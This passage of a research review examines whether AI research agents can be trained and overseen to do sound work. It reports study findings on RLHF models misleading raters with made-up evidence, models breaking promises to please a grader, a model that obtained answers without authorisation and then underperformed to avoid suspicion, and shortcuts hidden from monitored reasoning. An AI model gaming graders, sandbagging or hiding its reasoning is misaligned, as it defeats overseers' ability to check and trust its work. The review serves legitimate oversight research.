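Some critics of the argument think false confidence is the wrong thing to worry about. They argue that people who know agents produce a lot of flawed work, but can't tell which parts are flawed, will give all of it less weight. A million AI-written papers might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand human ones would. On this view, automation would produce much less usable knowledge than people had hoped for, but it wouldn't mislead them.

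This is a good objection to any account in which researchers believe whatever agents tell them, but researchers also have to discount the evidence in the right way. Suppose the researchers in the earlier example treat each passed test as much weaker evidence, as if an unsafe model would pass it 90% of the time instead of 50%. Ten passes then lower their estimate of the risk only from 50% to 26%, which is suitably cautious. A hundred passes lower it to about 0.003%, although the true figure is still about 9% because of the shared assumption. If agents can keep adding studies, giving each one less weight only delays the false confidence. The researchers need to limit the total weight of all studies that share an assumption, which requires knowing what the studies share.

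It's also unclear whether people discount AI work enough. In the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, ChatGPT made researchers worse at finding major errors, possibly because they trusted it too much. Companies also have a commercial reason to trust their agents, because every check by a person slows the work down. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

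Discounting the agents' research also leaves people closer to what they already believed. If a company won't release a model without strong evidence that it is safe, ignoring weak evidence mainly causes delay. If the company already thinks the model is probably safe and plans to release it unless someone finds a problem, discounting the research won't stop the release and could lead the company to dismiss a real warning.

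## Can agents be trained and overseen to do sound research, not just convincing research?

Giving AI research less weight protects people from trusting it too much, but it doesn't improve the research. Agents that do sound research would be more useful. Whether developers can build them depends largely on what they reward in training, and for much of research, approval is the easiest thing to reward.

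The standard way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers the reward model scores highly. This rewards right answers when raters can tell whether an answer is right. But suppose a paper has a flaw that would take three days to find, and the rater spends an hour on it. The flawed paper gets the same rating as a sound one, so training does nothing to discourage the flaw. If a confident tone or a tidy argument raises the rating, training will reinforce those qualities.

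### What happened when models trained on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with two small models. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Before and after the training, 35 experienced readers judged whether the answers were correct, with three minutes per question, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

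| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

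The models were barely more accurate than before, but people approved of them more. In the first row, readers ended up wrong on 58.5% of two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The readers and students tried at least as hard when checking the trained model's work, and the students spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models did become more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

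After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers included more believable made-up evidence, such as statistics, and no longer contradicted themselves. The programming model's code was tangled and hard to read, so the students relied on running a few tests. In one case, its program passed every test the student had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

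These results are from small, old models, and peer reviewers have more than three minutes. The programming result also partly reflects the choice of reward. The researchers had no large set of human ratings for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The reading results are harder to dismiss, because both rewards came from ordinary human judgements and the raters for one had no time limit. The experiment shows that standard training can produce persuasive errors without anyone asking for them, but not how common those errors are in current models.

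### Models that side with their grader

Much of today's training uses an automated grader, such as a program that runs tests on the model's code. A model may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to work out what earns a high score. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards good work.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

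The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. The late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The same trend appeared, on average, across 14 sets of coding tasks in which the grader and users supposedly preferred different trivial styles, such as single or double quotation marks. The late snapshots were more inclined to follow the grader's supposed preference.

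OpenAI had given these snapshots no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The promise test is also a single scenario, and invented documents may change more than the one belief they are meant to change. But when Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party, such as users or the company's leadership, the method correctly identified which one.

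An agent's good record on checked research may be weak evidence of how well it does unchecked research. An agent that tries to satisfy its grader will correct for multiple testing if it expects someone to look for the correction, but may not otherwise. Punishing it for a bad analysis might improve its habits or only teach it which mistakes get noticed. Some models also recognise tests for this tendency. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference over the graders' because it thought the graders would reward that choice.

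### Research tasks with an answer key

If approval is a poor reward, developers can train agents on research questions to which they already know the answer. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-R1*, did this for hypothesis tests. Published studies make poor training material, because they report selected results and their data need cleaning. So the researchers simulated studies instead:

1. For each of 27 statistical methods, a language model writes a program that simulates data suited to that method, and the researchers check it.
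2. The researchers set the sample size and the size of the effect, which can be zero, borderline or medium.
3. The program generates a dataset, runs the standard method on it, and saves the p-value and the verdict as the answer key.
4. A template turns the dataset into a realistic question, such as whether a new battery formulation makes laptop batteries last longer.
5. The agent gets the question, the data and a description of the study, and has to choose a method, run it and report a p-value.

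One of the 8,642 tasks is to determine whether two groups of servers differ in how fast they respond to 200 web requests. A few requests are extremely slow. A Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the response times, gives p = 0.018. Welch's t-test compares the averages, which the slow requests distort, and gives p = 0.071. The answer key contains the Mann–Whitney result.

The p-value accounts for 90% of the reward and the verdict for 10%. To compare p-values, Miao and colleagues convert them to z-scores, which measure how many standard errors a result is from zero. Otherwise, the trivial difference between 0.5 and 0.6 would count the same as the enormous one between 0.1 and almost 0. If the agent's z-score is z and the correct one is z*, the closeness is

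e^(−|z − z*|)

Here the t-test gives z = 1.80 and the Mann–Whitney test gives z* = 2.36, so the closeness is 0.58. An agent that used the t-test would score 0.9 × 0.58 = 0.52, with no credit for its verdict, while one that used the Mann–Whitney test would score 1.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained it on the simulated tasks with this reward. To test it, they built P-Bench, a set of 425 questions on real data from economics, biology and medicine. The answer keys come from rerunning the original analyses, and statisticians checked each task.

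| Model | Easy tasks: right verdict | Easy tasks: right verdict and close p-value | Hard tasks: right verdict | Hard tasks: right verdict and close p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 61.4% | 36.3% | 37.5% | 13.2% |
| The same model as Fisher-R1 | 87.0% | 65.7% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Larger Fisher-R1 | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |

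That is a big improvement for a small model, which roughly matched GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model that OpenAI has since replaced. The absolute scores on the hard tasks are still poor. Always giving the more common of the two possible verdicts would be right at least half the time. By a stricter standard, even the best model in the table succeeded only a third of the time.

The training also improved Fisher-R1's scores more than its grasp of statistics. Miao and colleagues reviewed one attempt at each P-Bench task from before training and one from after. The largest change was a drop in operational failures, from 43.5% of runs to 8.5%. Errors in choosing the method fell only from 11.8% to 6.8%. Fisher-R1 solved 118 tasks that the original model had failed, but its total rose by only 88, so it must have failed about 30 that the original had solved. It also did much worse on datasets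 with planted problems such as missing values and outliers (23.1%, compared with 57.2% on clean data). Only 60 variants of the training tasks had such problems, so training on more of them might help.

### Does the skill carry over to questions without a key?

Fisher-R1 gives some reason for optimism. It trained on simulated data and improved on real data, and none of the P-Bench questions closely resembled its training questions. An agent that has learned to look for outliers before choosing a statistical test will probably also do so when there is no answer key.

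But every P-Bench task gives the agent one hypothesis and asks for one p-value. The agents in the p-hacking experiments mostly went wrong when they decided which of many results to report. Miao and colleagues say that their work doesn't cover corrections for multiple comparisons or the practical importance of an effect. An agent could get a perfect score on P-Bench and still report the best of 100 specifications. Developers could extend the method to cover this by asking an agent for a compelling finding in a simulated dataset with no effects, and using a program to reward it for answering that there isn't one.

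An answer key also sets one method as correct when statisticians may accept several. Some would defend the t-test in the server example, since a company may care about average response times. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that several methods can be defensible and leave the choice of method out of the reward, but an agent that picks a different defensible method still loses points if its p-value differs from the key's. Training thousands of agents this way would remove many careless mistakes but also make their analyses more alike.

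For some research tasks, no one can write an answer key. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such hard-to-supervise tasks are common in AI safety research, and give the example of designing an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train an agent on a similar task they can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests. The agent may learn what makes models behave honestly, or only what makes them pass those tests. To find out, someone would have to judge the experiments it designs, which people can't do reliably.

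Some people think training on a wider range of gradable tasks will solve this, because models have also become good at things like writing, which no program can grade. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are decent judges of writing, so models could learn it from feedback. Wider training could still work, but their argument removes one of the better reasons to expect it to.

### How debate and decomposition work

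Scalable oversight means methods that help people judge AI work they could not judge reliably unaided. Take the claim that immigration reduces support for the welfare state, on which both agents and human teams have reached opposite conclusions. Suppose an agent submits a long analysis in favour of it. A judge who isn't a specialist can't say whether the analysis as a whole is right, but may be able to answer smaller questions:

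- Do the numbers in the text match the output of the code?
- Do the countries in the sample fit the claim?
- Does the claim concern how many immigrants live in a country or how many have recently arrived, and does the analysis measure the right one?
- Did the agent settle on its main specification before it saw the results?
- Could something else, such as a recession, explain the pattern?

In decomposition, an agent can split any question that is still too hard into smaller ones, whose answers then determine the answer to the original question.

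Debate spares the judge from having to answer every question about the analysis. One agent defends the analysis, another attacks it, and the developer rewards whichever convinces the judge. Suppose the critic objects that the analysis leaves out Eastern Europe, and the defender replies that including it would make no difference. The judge can settle this one factual dispute by adding those countries and rerunning the code. If the estimate changes sign, the defender loses, and the judge never has to consider the recession. The hope is that a false claim has at least one weak step and that a capable critic will find it. If so, an agent should earn more reward by making claims it can defend at every step.

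Experiments on simpler questions have been encouraging. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which found that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers, as well as work on critiques and on test cases written by AI. But they point out that most of these studies did not test whether the help works against subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training on approval produces. The randomised trial of AI help with reproducing papers is also a reason for caution, because researchers with access to ChatGPT found fewer major errors than those without it. They had a general assistant rather than an opponent trained to find faults, so a debate might have gone better.

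### Two objections

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these methods will work for the research that matters most, partly because the small questions still need judgement. A script can show what happens when Eastern Europe is included, but someone has to judge whether a claim about "the welfare state" ought to cover countries with a very different history, and experts disagree about such things. Existing methods rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct answer to each small question.

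Small mistakes add up too. If a claim rests on ten steps and the judge has an independent 95% chance of being right about each one, the judge will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Debate helps because the judge rules on only one or two steps, but an agent rewarded for winning may steer the argument towards whichever step the judge understands least. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still worthwhile if the small questions are easier to judge than the large one, but they say nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

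Their other objection is about combining the answers. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, where the conclusion holds if every step does. Empirical evidence is usually probabilistic, and how strongly the studies support a claim together depends on what they have in common, as with the ten safety tests that shared an assumption. A judge could answer every small question about the immigration studies correctly and still misjudge their combined strength.

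This seems to me the harder of the two problems to fix, since better judges would not remove it.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, which engineers sometimes use when assessing the safety of complex systems to map which pieces of evidence depend on which others. The map will only include the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This can reveal things that the finished work conceals. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anyone who saw only the submission would have taken it for an honest, imperfect result.

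In an earlier experiment at OpenAI, *CoT Monitoring*, one language model read another's reasoning to look for reward hacking. This could work far better than watching only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model. Developers may then want to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. But solution features that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

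Suppose the run began with 100 shortcuts, about 11 of which the model didn't mention in its reasoning. If 26% more telltale features means 26% more shortcuts, it ended with 126, about 46 of them unmentioned. Someone searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved, even though unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled. This was one small run and not part of any released model. But in a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often.

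Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. Keeping the reasoning away from the grader may not be enough. In toy experiments described in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for admitting in their final output that they had cheated, and the admissions disappeared from the reasoning too. Rewarding agents for papers without visible flaws might therefore also train them to leave evidence of flaws out of their logs.

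Visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do. This makes a clean trace log weaker evidence that a run was sound, though a log that admits a shortcut is still as strong evidence of one as before. Suppose 10% of an agent's runs contain a shortcut, and sound runs never mention one. A log that mentions no shortcut then lowers the chance that there was one from 10% to 1.2% with the rates from the start of Google's run, but only to 3.9% with the rates from the end.

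Auditors can still rely on the parts of the log that the model doesn't write, such as the record of which commands ran and which files the agent opened. Developers could also help by disclosing whether the reasoning was exposed to a grader during training, because outside researchers have no way to find out.

Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8 that found signs the model was aware of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Such monitors need careful testing. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar technique, it was almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but little better than guessing at spotting the errors that their own training had produced.

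### How to measure progress

It is hard to test whether oversight works on questions that nobody can answer. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose several tests using cases where the organisers know the answer and the people or agents under test do not.

One approach is to use finished research projects that are newer than the model's training data. Evaluators give an agent the notes, code and meeting records up to some point, ask it to carry on, and compare its work with what the human researchers did next and what they found. The same projects could be used to test whether training on gradable tasks carries over to real research. Few projects are new enough to test recent models, but more are available for older models, whose training data ends earlier. The original researchers may also have been wrong, so the best projects would be ones that others have since replicated.

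Another test uses tasks that experts can judge and novices can't. Novices judge an agent's work with and without help from a method such as debate, and researchers compare their judgments with the experts' to see whether the help made the novices more accurate. This is probably the easiest test to run now, and it would allow a fair comparison between methods. It can't show what happens when the experts all make the same mistake.

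The organisers could also have one team use an agent to plant errors in a body of papers, and another team try to find them with the help of its own agents. This would show which kinds of error go undetected and which review procedures catch the most. Planted errors may be unlike natural ones, as the failed detection technique showed, so including some real errors that took years to discover would make the test more convincing.

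One proposal addresses the volume of AI research. An agent reads a large literature, then carries out a few new studies designed to capture its findings. A second agent sees only the new studies and tries to predict the original papers' conclusions. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the new studies score. People could then check a few studies thoroughly instead of skimming thousands, and would have fewer dependencies between studies to trace. But the score measures agreement with the literature, not truth, so the new studies could repeat any false assumption the original papers share.
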